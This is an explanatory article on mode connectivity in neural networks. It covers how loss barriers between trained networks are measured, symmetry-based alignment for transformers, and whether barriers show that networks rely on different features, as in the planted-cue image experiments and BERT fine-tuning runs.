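# Using loss-landscape mode connectivity to steer how neural networks generalise

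## What are connected solutions, and how is a loss barrier measured?

Mode connectivity is the finding that two separately trained neural networks are often joined by a continuous path of networks that all perform about as well as the two at its ends. Researchers first studied it to learn about the geometry of training. They later became interested in it as a possible way to influence what a network learns, because two networks with the same training score can rely on different input features and may then behave differently on other data.

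A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and a mid-sized language model has several billion. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over a set of examples. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a few randomly chosen training examples. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A solution, also called a minimiser or a mode, is a setting of the weights that training has reached and that has a low training loss. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing solution, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data.

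Usually, many solutions fit the same training data. Suppose that in a collection of photographs every boat is on water and every car is on a road. One network may separate the two classes by the shape of the object and another by the background. Both can reach a training loss near zero. The background is then a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The two networks make different predictions on out-of-distribution data (data from a different source or made under different conditions), such as photographs of boats on trailers.

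### Paths and barriers

A network with *d* weights is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and the loss assigns a height to every point. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be two solutions of networks with the same architecture. The straight path between them is

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each weight moves at a constant rate from its value in the first network to its value in the second, so at $t = 1/2$ it is the average of the two. Because the layers are not linear, the network at that point does not in general compute the average of the two networks' outputs, and what it computes may be useless.

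A quadratic path bends. It has a third set of weights, $\theta_C$, which pulls the route to one side:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_C + t^2\,\theta_B.$$

Only $\theta_C$ is trained, and it can start at the average of the two fixed ends. Each training step draws a random $t$ between 0 and 1, builds the network $\theta(t)$, measures its loss on a batch of training examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\theta_C$ is $2t(1-t)$ times the gradient at $\theta(t)$, so $\theta_C$ moves most when $t$ is near 1/2 and hardly at all when $t$ is near 0 or 1. Over many steps this lowers the average loss along the path but not necessarily the highest loss, so the experimenter still has to measure the loss along the finished path to look for a peak.

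For straight paths the usual measure is the loss barrier. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it as the largest rise in loss above the weighted average of the losses at the ends:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0 \le t \le 1} \Big( L(\theta(t)) - (1-t)\,L(\theta_A) - t\,L(\theta_B) \Big).$$

The expression in the brackets is zero at both ends, so a barrier is never negative. Two solutions with comparable losses have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero. A connected region, or basin, is a set of solutions in which the straight line between any two has no barrier. Every pair has to be checked, not just neighbours, because in a curved valley one solution can have barrier-free lines to two others while the line between those two passes through higher loss.

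### An example with two hidden units

The function relu(*z*) returns *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two hidden units and two weights,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + \mathrm{relu}(w_2 x),$$

and ask it to compute the absolute value |*x*|, with the inputs 1 and −1 as its data. The weights (1, −1) do this exactly: the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. The weights (−1, 1) do it too, with the roles exchanged. Both solutions have a loss of 0. Halfway along the straight line between them both weights are 0, the output is 0 for every input, and the squared error is 1 at *x* = 1 and 1 at *x* = −1. The barrier is 1, although the two networks compute the same function.

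Swapping the second network's two hidden units turns (−1, 1) into (1, −1). Its outputs do not change, because the order of a sum does not matter, but it is now at the same point as the first network, so there is no longer a barrier between them.

Bending the path lowers the barrier here but cannot remove it. The quadratic path with middle point (1, 1) has a peak loss of about 0.51, about half that of the straight line. No path can have a peak below 0.5, because the first weight must pass through 0 on its way from 1 to −1, and the one remaining unit can then fit only one of the two inputs. Adding a third hidden unit makes a path without a barrier possible. It runs in straight segments from (1, −1, 0) to (0, −1, 1), then to (−1, 0, 1), then to (−1, 1, 0). On each segment, one unit's weight shrinks to 0 while an idle unit's weight grows to replace it, so the network computes |*x*| at every point.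 The direct line from (1, −1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0) still passes through zero and still has a barrier of 1. The larger network's spare capacity therefore connects the two solutions, but not linearly.

### From curved paths to straight ones

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) dates the empirical discovery of mode connectivity to 2018, when Timur Garipov's group and Felix Draxler's group found curves between trained networks along which training and test loss stayed almost constant. Garipov's group used quadratic curves and chains of straight segments. Draxler's group started with a straight line between the networks and bent it by optimising a series of points along it. The results were evidence against the view that each trained network sits in its own isolated minimum of the loss.

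In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed that networks which share a short period of initial training and then train separately end up linearly connected, meaning connected by a straight line. The same year, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found the same for networks that start from the same pretrained weights. This is usual in fine-tuning, where many people start from one public model.

Networks trained from unrelated random starts usually have a barrier between them. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the order of the hidden units causes this barrier, as in the |*x*| example, and that all solutions found by SGD would be linearly connected after a suitable reordering. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then developed Git Re-Basin, a set of algorithms for permutation alignment, which means searching for this reordering. Their method removed the barrier, but only for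 networks with one type of normalisation layer and 16 to 32 times the usual width, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP*. Keller Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to other normalisation schemes by rescaling the activity inside the interpolated network. Results outside computer vision were less consistent. In 2023, a separate line of research began on whether a barrier can indicate a difference in learned features.

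### Which symmetries hide a connection

Here, a symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. The best known is reordering the hidden units in a layer. A layer of 512 units can be ordered in more than 10 to the power 1,000 ways. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, have further symmetries. Theus and colleagues sort them into four classes of increasing generality.

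- Permutations reorder units. They apply wherever a layer treats each unit separately.
- Semi-permutations also allow one unit to be split into weaker copies that share its work. This is possible for relu, since relu(*x*) equals relu(*αx*) plus relu((1 − *α*)*x*) for any *α* between 0 and 1, and for attention heads, the parallel components of a transformer layer that move information between positions in the input, because the layer simply adds up their contributions.
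- Orthogonal transformations are rotations and reflections. A transformer passes a long vector from layer to layer, and a common normalisation step depends on the length of that vector but not on its direction. One can rotate the whole vector and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads it.
- Invertible transformations apply where two weight matrices are multiplied with nothing in between. Any invertible matrix can go into the first and its inverse into the second. Attention heads contain two such pairs.

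The last class is smaller in many current models than the general description suggests. Rotary position encoding, which most recent language models use to represent word order, inserts a rotation between two of the matrices in each attention head, so an arbitrary matrix and its inverse no longer cancel. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that the only remaining symmetries are a separate rotation and scaling for each pair of coordinates. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in the symmetry from 16,384 to 128. The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position signal to the input, doesn't change the symmetries. An alignment method that doesn't account for this difference will change what the network computes, when it should change only the weights. In their experiments, whether networks were linearly connected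 varied with the encoding.

Scale is a symmetry too, and it can produce a barrier of any size. The network *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x* computes *x* with weights (1, 1), and also with (10, 0.1). At the midpoint the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, so the output is about 3 times the input and the squared error at *x* = 1 is 4.1. If the second solution is (100, 0.01) instead, the midpoint error is about 600. The curve on which *w*₁ grows while *w*₂ shrinks in proportion has zero loss throughout. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for networks with an activation such as leaky ReLU between the last two layers. They show that two perfect solutions can lie in the same connected piece of the landscape and still have an arbitrarily high barrier on the straight line between them. The construction needs weights of very unequal size, and limiting the size of the weights limits the barrier. They suggest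 that SGD reaches only a small part of all solutions, which would explain why such extreme pairs do not occur in practice.

The same paper proves that the set of perfect solutions has 2^(*l* − 1) separate pieces in a simple case, a network of *l* square layers with no activation function between them, trained on data of full rank. This number doesn't depend on the width, and with two or more units per layer, permutations are enough to get from any piece to any other. The result supports Entezari's conjecture in this simple case, but only for curved paths. Requiring straight paths is a stronger condition, and the evidence for it is experimental.

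### Where straight connections have been found

Aligning two networks means searching through their symmetries for versions that lie close together. Weight matching pairs the parts of the two networks whose weights are most alike, and needs no data. Learned matching, which Theus and colleagues introduced for the full set of transformer symmetries, trains the alignment. It builds a network near the middle of the line between the two networks, measures its loss on the task, and adjusts the alignment to reduce that loss. The functions at the two ends cannot change because the search is confined to symmetries.

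Their vision transformers had six layers and were trained on small image datasets from different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.00 after alignment. When they allowed only permutations on the vector that runs between layers, a barrier of 0.45 remained. For two small language models in the style of GPT-2, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41 after full alignment, but only to 1.58 when that vector could only be permuted. Reordering thus removes most of the barrier, and rotation removes much of the rest.

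Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to public models of up to about seven billion weights. They added the symmetries inside the attention heads and adjusted both networks towards each other instead of fitting one to the other. The models in each pair differed in more than their random seed. In each Pythia pair, for example, one model was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed.

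| Pair of networks | Test data | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2-style models | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | WikiText | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | WikiText | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
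| LLaMA-style, 1.8 billion weights | WikiText | 7.50 | 0.55 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | WikiText | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

For language models, a loss barrier can be expressed as a rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. A barrier of 0.18 multiplies perplexity by 1.2, while the barrier of 1.53 between the two OLMo models multiplies it by 4.6, from about 11 to 52. Size alone cannot explain the large OLMo barrier, since the Pythia pair is nearly the same size and has a much lower one. Li and Shen suggest training data, initialisation and the course of training as likely causes but do not test them. For the large vision transformers, accuracy on ImageNet is 86 and 83 per cent at the ends and 69 per cent at the worst point in between. Without alignment, it drops to about 0.1 per cent, which is chance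 for a thousand classes. Models at this scale therefore tend to be linearly connected once aligned, but the barrier is "near-zero" only for some pairs.

For other kinds of model, the evidence covers only bent paths. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) connected networks without aligning them first. They tested a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and a small version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Their algorithm moves a group of one network's layers a small step towards the other network, rescales those layers to keep their usual spread of weights, and retrains until the loss is low again. It repeats this thousands of times, bringing in further layers along the way. The diffusion model's path took 16,400 steps and 59 hours on one graphics card, and training loss stayed below 0.04 throughout.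 For the CLIP model, the loss stayed below 0.09, while the older method of Draxler's group gave a path that peaked at 6.69. They connected only one pair of networks for each type of model, so the result shows that such paths exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

### What can mislead the measurement

Papers differ in how they calculate the barrier. Li and Shen, like Kiss and colleagues, subtract the plain average of the two end losses rather than the weighted average. The two versions agree when the end losses are equal. If the loss rises evenly from 0.2 at one end to 0.6 at the other, the weighted formula gives a barrier of 0, while the plain average gives 0.2 even though the path has no hump. Measuring the loss at widely spaced points can also miss a narrow peak between them. Yao and colleagues checked for this on their CLIP path by testing 20 extra points between each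 pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and the highest training loss rose by less than 5.3 per cent.

A small barrier after alignment is good evidence that two networks are connected, but a large one is only weak evidence against a connection, because the search may have missed a better alignment. Li and Shen prove that moving both networks allows exactly the same alignments as moving one. Yet with the rest of the method unchanged, the barrier for their middle-sized vision transformers was 1.05 when only one network moved and 0.82 when both did. Part of the 1.05 therefore came from poor optimisation rather than the landscape, and nobody knows how much of the 0.82 did too. Weight matching, which takes little compute, left the same pair at 6.50, against 6.57 with no alignment. An experimenter who tried only weight matching would have concluded that the two networks lie in unrelated regions.

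A small barrier is less reliable evidence when the alignment was trained on the same kind of text used to measure it. Li and Shen trained their alignment on the training portion of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on its test portion. On the aligned line between the two largest Pythia models, perplexity starts at 13.2, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, rises to 15.7 in the middle and falls again before the other end. There is no such dip without alignment. The most likely explanation is that the alignment, which cannot change how the two end models perform, has fitted the models between them to Wikipedia prose. Measured from the bottom of the dip, the loss barrier is about 0.48 rather than the reported 0.18.

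Tests on other tasks support the same conclusion. The original Pythia model with one billion weights correctly answers 84 per cent of the questions in SciQ, a set of school science questions, and 57 per cent of those in another set, ARC-Easy. The aligned and interpolated model scores 64 and 37 per cent, well above the unaligned mixture's 36 and 29 per cent but well below what one would expect from a barrier of 0.23 on WikiText.

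Kiss and colleagues describe a smaller effect, the Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak (BUMP). It is a peak in test accuracy, not in loss, and despite its name it lies near the two ends of an aligned path. They trained 100 ResNet-20 image classifiers at each of several widths, formed 50 pairs, aligned them by permutation and measured accuracy along the line between each pair. For the networks with 16 times the standard width, a point one tenth of the way along was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer end, or 18 more correct images out of 10,000. The gain also appeared early in training, and it grew to about 1.5 points when they deleted 95 per cent of the weights and accuracy had dropped to around 75 per cent. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, nor did adding noise to the outputs. This is evidence against a simple regularisation effect,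 but the cause is still unknown.

The barrier formula does not capture this, since it uses only the highest loss on the line. Reporting the best network on the line, however, can mislead. In the unaligned pairs of the same width, accuracy at the fixed point fell by 0.07 points. When Kiss and colleagues instead used the test set to pick the best point for each pair, accuracy rose by 0.06 points. The search included the ends of the line, so it could not have shown a drop in accuracy. They flag the problem and report both figures.

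Low loss is also a less reliable sign of quality for some models than for others. Along the diffusion path of Yao and colleagues, training loss stayed almost flat, but loss on held-out images rose as high as 0.15. They also had 41 networks from the path generate 1,000 images each and scored the images by their statistical resemblance to real photographs. The networks between the two endpoints generally scored worse than the endpoints.

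## Does a loss barrier show that two networks rely on different features?

A barrier that remains after alignment may come from a poor search for the alignment, but it may also mean that the two networks solve the task in different ways. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that if no symmetry removes the barrier between two solutions, the networks rely on different features of the input. Their experiments fit the conjecture but do not establish it. The converse is false, since two networks can rely on different features and have no barrier between them.

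### Mechanistic similarity

Lubana and colleagues start with an idealised account of how data arise, in which each example comes from a list of independent factors, such as the shape of the object, the background and the lighting. A generating process turns the factors into an input and a label, and each input corresponds to only one list of factors. A unit intervention changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. In a photograph of a boat on water, it could replace the water with a road.

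A network is invariant to an intervention if randomising that factor leaves its loss unchanged:

$$L(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\, L(\theta; D_{i \to \alpha}) \,\big].$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, and $D_{i \to \alpha}$ is the same dataset with factor $i$ set to $\alpha$ in every example and the original labels kept. The expectation averages over random values of $\alpha$. Let $I(\theta)$ be the set of interventions to which the network with weights $\theta$ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar when $I(\theta_A) = I(\theta_B)$, meaning that the same changes to the input leave both networks' losses unaffected.

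A network that recognises boats by their shape is invariant to changes of background, while one that recognises them by the water is invariant to changes of shape. The two are mechanistically dissimilar even if both have a training loss of zero. Despite the word "mechanistically", the definition compares only invariances and not the computation inside the networks, so two networks that detect shape in quite different ways count as similar. The result also depends on which interventions the experimenter has listed. In practice the loss nearly always changes a little, so the experimenter must also judge how large a change matters.

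Lubana and colleagues prove that a network invariant to each of two unit interventions is also invariant to both together. The proof requires the invariance to hold for all inputs, including combinations of factors that never occur in training. Data with a spurious cue lack many of these combinations, because the cue is correlated with the label, so testing features one at a time on such data can miss a network's reliance on them. Suppose three cues, each with two possible values, all match the label, and a network takes a majority vote among them. Randomising any one cue leaves the vote correct, so an experimenter who tested the cues one at a time would conclude that the network ignores all three. Yet randomising two cues at once makes the vote wrong a quarter of the time.

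### Why the conjecture concerns straight lines

The existence of some low-loss path between two solutions gives no information about their features. Lubana and colleagues prove that, given enough spare units, a continuous path without a barrier joins any two solutions, including mechanistically dissimilar ones. They derive this from a theorem by Berfin Simsek and colleagues, which requires only one more unit in each layer than the minimum needed to fit the data. The spare unit has the same role as the third hidden unit in the |*x*| example. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function that is not zero at zero, which excludes relu but not smooth functions close to it.

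The conjecture therefore concerns only straight lines. If it is correct, two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar whenever a loss barrier remains on the line between them, even after allowing for symmetries.

This second wording makes it clear that two networks would refute the conjecture if they relied on the same features and had a barrier that no symmetry could remove. A pair with different features and a barrier is consistent with the conjecture but hardly tests it. An experimenter also needs pairs with the same features, to see whether a symmetry removes their barriers.

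The conjecture also offers a way to interpret the earlier one by Entezari's group, that SGD solutions are linearly connected after reordering. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label (simplicity bias), so networks trained on the same data often rely on the same features. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why earlier researchers found such simple paths between trained networks.

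### Networks trained with and without a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard image collections to control which features their networks learned. In the first dataset, each CIFAR-10 image has a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position depends on the class. In the second, the box appears in images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second, so a network needs both to identify the class from the box. The third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with one type of clothing for each class.

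They trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on these datasets and on the original images, varying the proportion of training images that had the cue. They used four counterfactual test sets to distinguish reliance on the cue from reliance on the picture. Networks that rely entirely on one or the other should produce the following results.

| Test set | What changes | Network relying only on the cue | Network relying only on the picture |
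|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | Nothing: cue and picture both match the label | Accurate | Accurate |
| Without cue | The cue is absent | Near chance | Accurate |
| Random cue | The cue no longer matches the label | Near chance | Accurate |
| Random image | The picture comes from another class, but the cue stays | Accurate | Near chance |

On CIFAR-10 with box cues, the ResNet-18 trained without the cue was as accurate with a random cue as with a correct one. The ResNet-18 trained with the cue was substantially less accurate when the cue was random. The two networks were therefore mechanistically dissimilar, as the experimenters had intended.

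Lubana and colleagues then measured accuracy along several paths between the two networks. They trained one quadratic path on images with cues and another on images without, and easily found quadratic paths without a barrier. The straight line had a barrier both before and after permutation alignment, which reorders the units. The pattern was the same for VGG-13 and the other two datasets.

The quadratic paths kept accuracy high only on the kind of data used to find them. A path that did so on images with cues failed to on the counterfactual test sets, because the networks along it responded differently to the cue. The training loss can therefore stay flat along a curve while the features the networks use change. Lubana and colleagues use the term mechanistic connectivity for a path on which the loss also stays low on every counterfactual dataset, and they found no such path between these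 pairs. This negative result follows largely from the choice of networks, since the two ends already behave differently on the counterfactual data.

On Dominoes, a network can fail the definition of invariance to a cue without using the information in that cue. As a baseline for a later experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on only 2,500 images without cues. Its accuracy was 48.5 per cent on pictures without clothing and 31 per cent on pictures with it, whether or not the clothing matched the class. Since correct and random clothing gave the same result, the network was not using the information in the clothing. The unfamiliar half of the image disrupted it. Under the definition, the network is still not invariant to the clothing, because adding it raises the loss. This problem did not arise with the box cue, where the same baseline on CIFAR-10 scored 47.5 per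 cent without the box and 47.4 per cent with it. On Dominoes, comparing correct with random clothing is therefore a better test of reliance than comparing images with and without clothing.

### How much of the barrier comes from the features?

Each pair in this experiment has one network trained with the cue and one trained without it. The experiment lacks, for comparison, a pair of separately trained ResNet-18 networks that both rely on the picture, aligned in the same way. If that pair also had a barrier after alignment, the barrier between the dissimilar networks would be much weaker evidence that they rely on different features.

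*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports barriers between networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with no planted cue. Pairs of standard-width VGG-16 and ResNet20 networks still had a barrier after alignment. For a pair of ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, alignment removed only 67 per cent of the barrier. The comparison with Lubana and colleagues is not exact, because ResNet-18 has wider layers than ResNet20 and may be easier to align. Still, a barrier between networks of ordinary width is not enough to show that they rely on different features.

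Normalisation can also create a barrier. Many image classifiers, including the standard ResNet-18, rescale the activity in each layer using statistics recorded during training. Those statistics are wrong for an interpolated network, whose activity tends to vary less than in the two original networks. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the statistics after interpolation, and *Rethinking Model Re-Basin and Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) also lists renormalisation, along with permutation, as a way to lower the barrier. Lubana and colleagues do not mention this step when describing their alignment. If they left it out, part of the barrier they measured is an artefact of normalisation.

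Their alignment also used only permutations. They argue that other symmetries matter little, because SGD rarely reaches the extreme solutions that rescaling can produce. This is reasonable for VGG and ResNet classifiers, but a test of the conjecture in transformers would need the wider set of symmetries, because rotations matter there too.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from networks that share a starting point, which avoids the alignment problem. Lubana and colleagues found that a loss barrier between a network and its fine-tuned version was associated with a change in how the network responded to the cue. Juneja and colleagues found a related pattern in text classifiers.

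### The theorem for one hidden layer

Although the abstract refers to the result as a demonstration, the main text presents it as a conjecture, with a proof only for a simplified case. The network in that case has one hidden layer of *N* relu units and averages their outputs:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{relu}(w_i \cdot x).$$

The proof assumes that both solutions fit the training data exactly. The data have labels 0 and 1 and contain features of different complexity, measured by a number *K*. When *K* = 0, a single threshold on the feature separates the classes. When *K* = 4, the feature's values fall into five bands labelled 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so separating the classes takes four thresholds.

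The first step is to show that if two solutions are linearly connected, the same units are active in both for every training example, once the units have been put in matching order. Both solutions have zero loss, so if there is no barrier, the loss is zero along the whole line between them, and the network's output for each training example stays constant. Each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so its output either follows a straight line or has one upward bend, where the unit switches on or off. Every unit has the same positive output weight, so these bends cannot cancel out. Since the network's output is constant, there can be no bends, and no unit switches on or off along the line.

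The second step is to show that features of different complexity lead to different patterns of active units. No reordering of the units can then make the patterns match, so a barrier must remain between the two networks.

Lubana and colleagues take this theorem as verification of their conjecture in the simplified setting, but it proves only that networks relying on different features have a barrier between them. Their conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies different features. To prove it, they would have to show that networks with the same features can always be given matching patterns of active units. Matching patterns would be sufficient because the output would then change linearly with the weights and stay correct all along the line between the two networks. They observe that similar networks have such patterns but do not prove it.

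The theorem also has weak points. The second step uses a formula in which each unit is active for a share 1/(2*K*) of inputs, which is undefined when *K* = 0. The argument about bends requires every output weight to be positive. Ordinary networks also have negative output weights, so a downward bend in one unit can cancel an upward bend in another. The positive weights also make *f* convex in its input, so it cannot equal 0 in two bands and 1 in the band between them, as a feature with *K* = 4 requires, unless it memorises the training examples from their noise. Lubana and colleagues describe the first step as quite general, but these restrictions make it hard to apply to a practical network.

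A small experiment in the same appendix is more useful because it includes the comparison missing from the image experiments. It used networks with 512 hidden units, trained on 50,000 examples that contained a simple feature (*K* = 0) and a complex one (*K* = 4). In some training sets, one feature was randomised so that only the other predicted the label. When both features were predictive, the network learned only the simple one. Randomising the complex feature did not change the network's loss, but randomising the simple one raised it to about 20 times its original value.

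They then tested the straight lines between networks. Two networks that relied on the simple feature were linearly connected without reordering. Two networks that relied on the complex feature, trained from different random starts, were linearly connected after reordering. Pairs with one network of each kind had a barrier both before and after reordering. The conjecture predicts all three results. They are the paper's best evidence about separately trained networks, but they come from artificial data and networks with a single hidden layer. These networks did learn the complex feature, which suggests they were not quite the networks described in the proof.

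### Different features without a barrier

A linear model is enough to refute the converse of the conjecture. Let *s* be the shape of an object and *c* a cue, each equal to 1 or −1, and let both equal the label *y* in every training example. The model computes

$$f(s,c) = w_s\, s + w_c\, c.$$

The network with weights (1, 0) uses only the shape, and the one with weights (0, 1) uses only the cue. On the straight line between them, the weights are $(1-t,\,t)$ and the output on the training data is $(1-t)y + ty = y$. Every point on the line fits the training data perfectly, so there is no barrier even though the two networks rely on different features.

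The difference appears on a counterfactual test set in which the cue is random. Half the time the cue still matches the label and the error is zero. Otherwise the output is $(1-2t)y$ and the squared error is $4t^2$, so the average loss over the test set is $2t^2$. This loss rises from 0 at the shape end ($t=0$) to 0.5 in the middle and 2 at the cue end ($t=1$). The curve lies below the straight line from 0 to 2, so the barrier formula gives zero even here. Identifying which feature a network uses therefore requires looking at the level of the loss rather than checking for a barrier.

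Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They note that one can interpolate between any two solutions of a system of linear equations, whatever features the solutions use, but that in a nonlinear network this requires the two features to be of similar complexity. Complexity matters because it affects which units are active on each example. If *s* and *c* are now 0 or 1, a single relu unit is active on exactly the same training examples whether it uses the shape or the cue, so the line between the two solutions has no barrier. If one feature needs one threshold and the other needs four, the patterns of active units differ and a barrier can appear.

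Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mainly theoretical, because SGD tends to use all the equally simple features that predict the label. This is true of the linear model when shape and cue agree in the training data, since gradient descent from zero weights gives both features the same gradient at every step and ends at (0.5, 0.5). But training on different data easily produces the two extreme solutions. If the cue is random during training, the model learns (1, 0), and if the shape is random, it learns (0, 1). Both models then fit data in which shape and cue agree. Lubana and colleagues also trained their dissimilar networks on different data.

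How often two networks that rely on different features have no barrier between them depends on how much the features differ in complexity. A box of nine pixels in a fixed position is far simpler than the shape of a horse or a lorry, so the planted cues made a barrier more likely. Background colour and surface texture may be much closer in complexity. Two networks that differ only in which of these they use could well be linearly connected, and an experimenter who relied on the barrier would miss the difference.

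Some accounts of the work conflate these claims. Lubana and colleagues' summary table marks dissimilar networks as not linearly connected, with the exceptions in a footnote. Several of their figure captions also describe linearly connected networks as mechanistically similar. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits them with proving that networks that cannot be linearly connected are dissimilar, but Lubana and colleagues only conjecture this. Informal summaries sometimes go further and treat a shared basin and shared generalisation as equivalent.

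### The same features with a barrier

A case of the opposite kind, with the same features and a barrier, appeared before the conjecture did. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand that decide whether $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$, for inputs between −1 and 1. Each has two hidden layers of two relu units. One network tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other does the tests in the reverse order. Working through their weights shows that both compute the same function,

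$$f(x) = -\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_2),$$

and classify an input as positive when the result is at least 0. Halfway along the straight line between them, the weights that carry the input cancel out and the output is −1 everywhere. That network gets every positive example wrong, which is a quarter of the data. There are four ways to reorder the hidden units, and none of them removes the barrier.

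The two networks compute the same function, so every intervention affects them equally and they are mechanistically similar. If the conjecture covered all solutions, this pair would refute it. However, Lubana and colleagues limit their analysis mainly to solutions found by SGD, and Ainsworth and colleagues use the example to argue that SGD is biased towards solutions that can be connected. The conjecture therefore depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the features those solutions use.

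Alignment also fails for some networks produced by ordinary training. Ainsworth and colleagues list VGG networks trained on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), networks in the early stages of training, and small MNIST networks trained by SGD with too low a learning rate. For these small networks, whether alignment succeeds depends on the learning rate, even though the task is the same. The learning rate may also change which features the networks use, but nobody has tested them for mechanistic similarity. Ainsworth and colleagues also consider it practically impossible to prove that two realistically wide networks have no barrier-free alignment, because nobody can check every reordering.

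A counterfactual test set shows more directly than a loss barrier whether two networks use a particular feature, but the experimenter has to know the feature and be able to change it without changing anything else. Measuring a barrier doesn't require knowing the feature, so a barrier is a useful first sign that two networks may differ in a way nobody has thought to test.

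## Do ordinary fine-tuning runs end in regions that generalise differently?

In the image experiments, planted cues ensured that the two networks learned different features. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for similar differences in ordinary fine-tuning, without planted cues. They compared text classifiers that had the same pretrained weights, training data and settings but different random seeds. Some pairs had a loss barrier between the two classifiers, which tended to make different mistakes on unusual sentences. The barriers were unexpected because Neyshabur's group had found none between fine-tuned image classifiers.

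### The tasks and the diagnostic sets

Every run started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each run added an output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on one of three tasks. The seed determined the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

- MNLI asks whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Min and Linzen had already trained 100 runs on it for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), where they found that runs with similar test scores varied widely on unusual sentences.
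- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Juneja and colleagues trained 100 runs on it.
- CoLA asks whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. They trained 48 runs on it.

A diagnostic set is a test set on which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS, the diagnostic set for MNLI, targets three shortcuts. A network that follows the lexical overlap shortcut predicts that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. For example, it predicts that "The pilot thanked the nurse" implies "The nurse thanked the pilot". The subsequence shortcut applies to any unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The waiters sneezed" from "The cook behind the waiters sneezed". The constituent shortcut applies to any complete grammatical unit in the premise, such as "The ferry was late" from "If the ferry was late, Anna took the bus".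 Juneja and colleagues used the HANS examples in which the shortcut fails. A network that always follows the shortcut scores 0 per cent on these examples, and one that guesses at random scores about 50 per cent.

PAWS-QQP does the same for questions, using pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, like "Can a landlord sue a tenant?" and "Can a tenant sue a landlord?" The out-of-distribution test for CoLA uses sentences from linguistics papers that the training set did not draw on.

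### Barriers between runs

Juneja and colleagues ranked the MNLI runs by their accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS and took the five best and the five worst. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI validation data at every tenth of the way along the straight lines between them. The best runs were well connected to each other, and so were the worst, but the loss rose along the lines between good runs and bad ones.

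The experiment therefore includes a comparison between separately trained runs that generalise alike, which Lubana and colleagues lacked in their image experiments. The order of the hidden units is also an unlikely cause of the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment method of Ainsworth's group within each attention head, the best match it found left every unit where it was, though they acknowledge that the search may have missed a better one.

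The worst runs were connected to each other, so connection alone does not indicate good generalisation. Tran and colleagues observed that linearly connected transformers generalised better in their experiments, but that pattern does not always hold.

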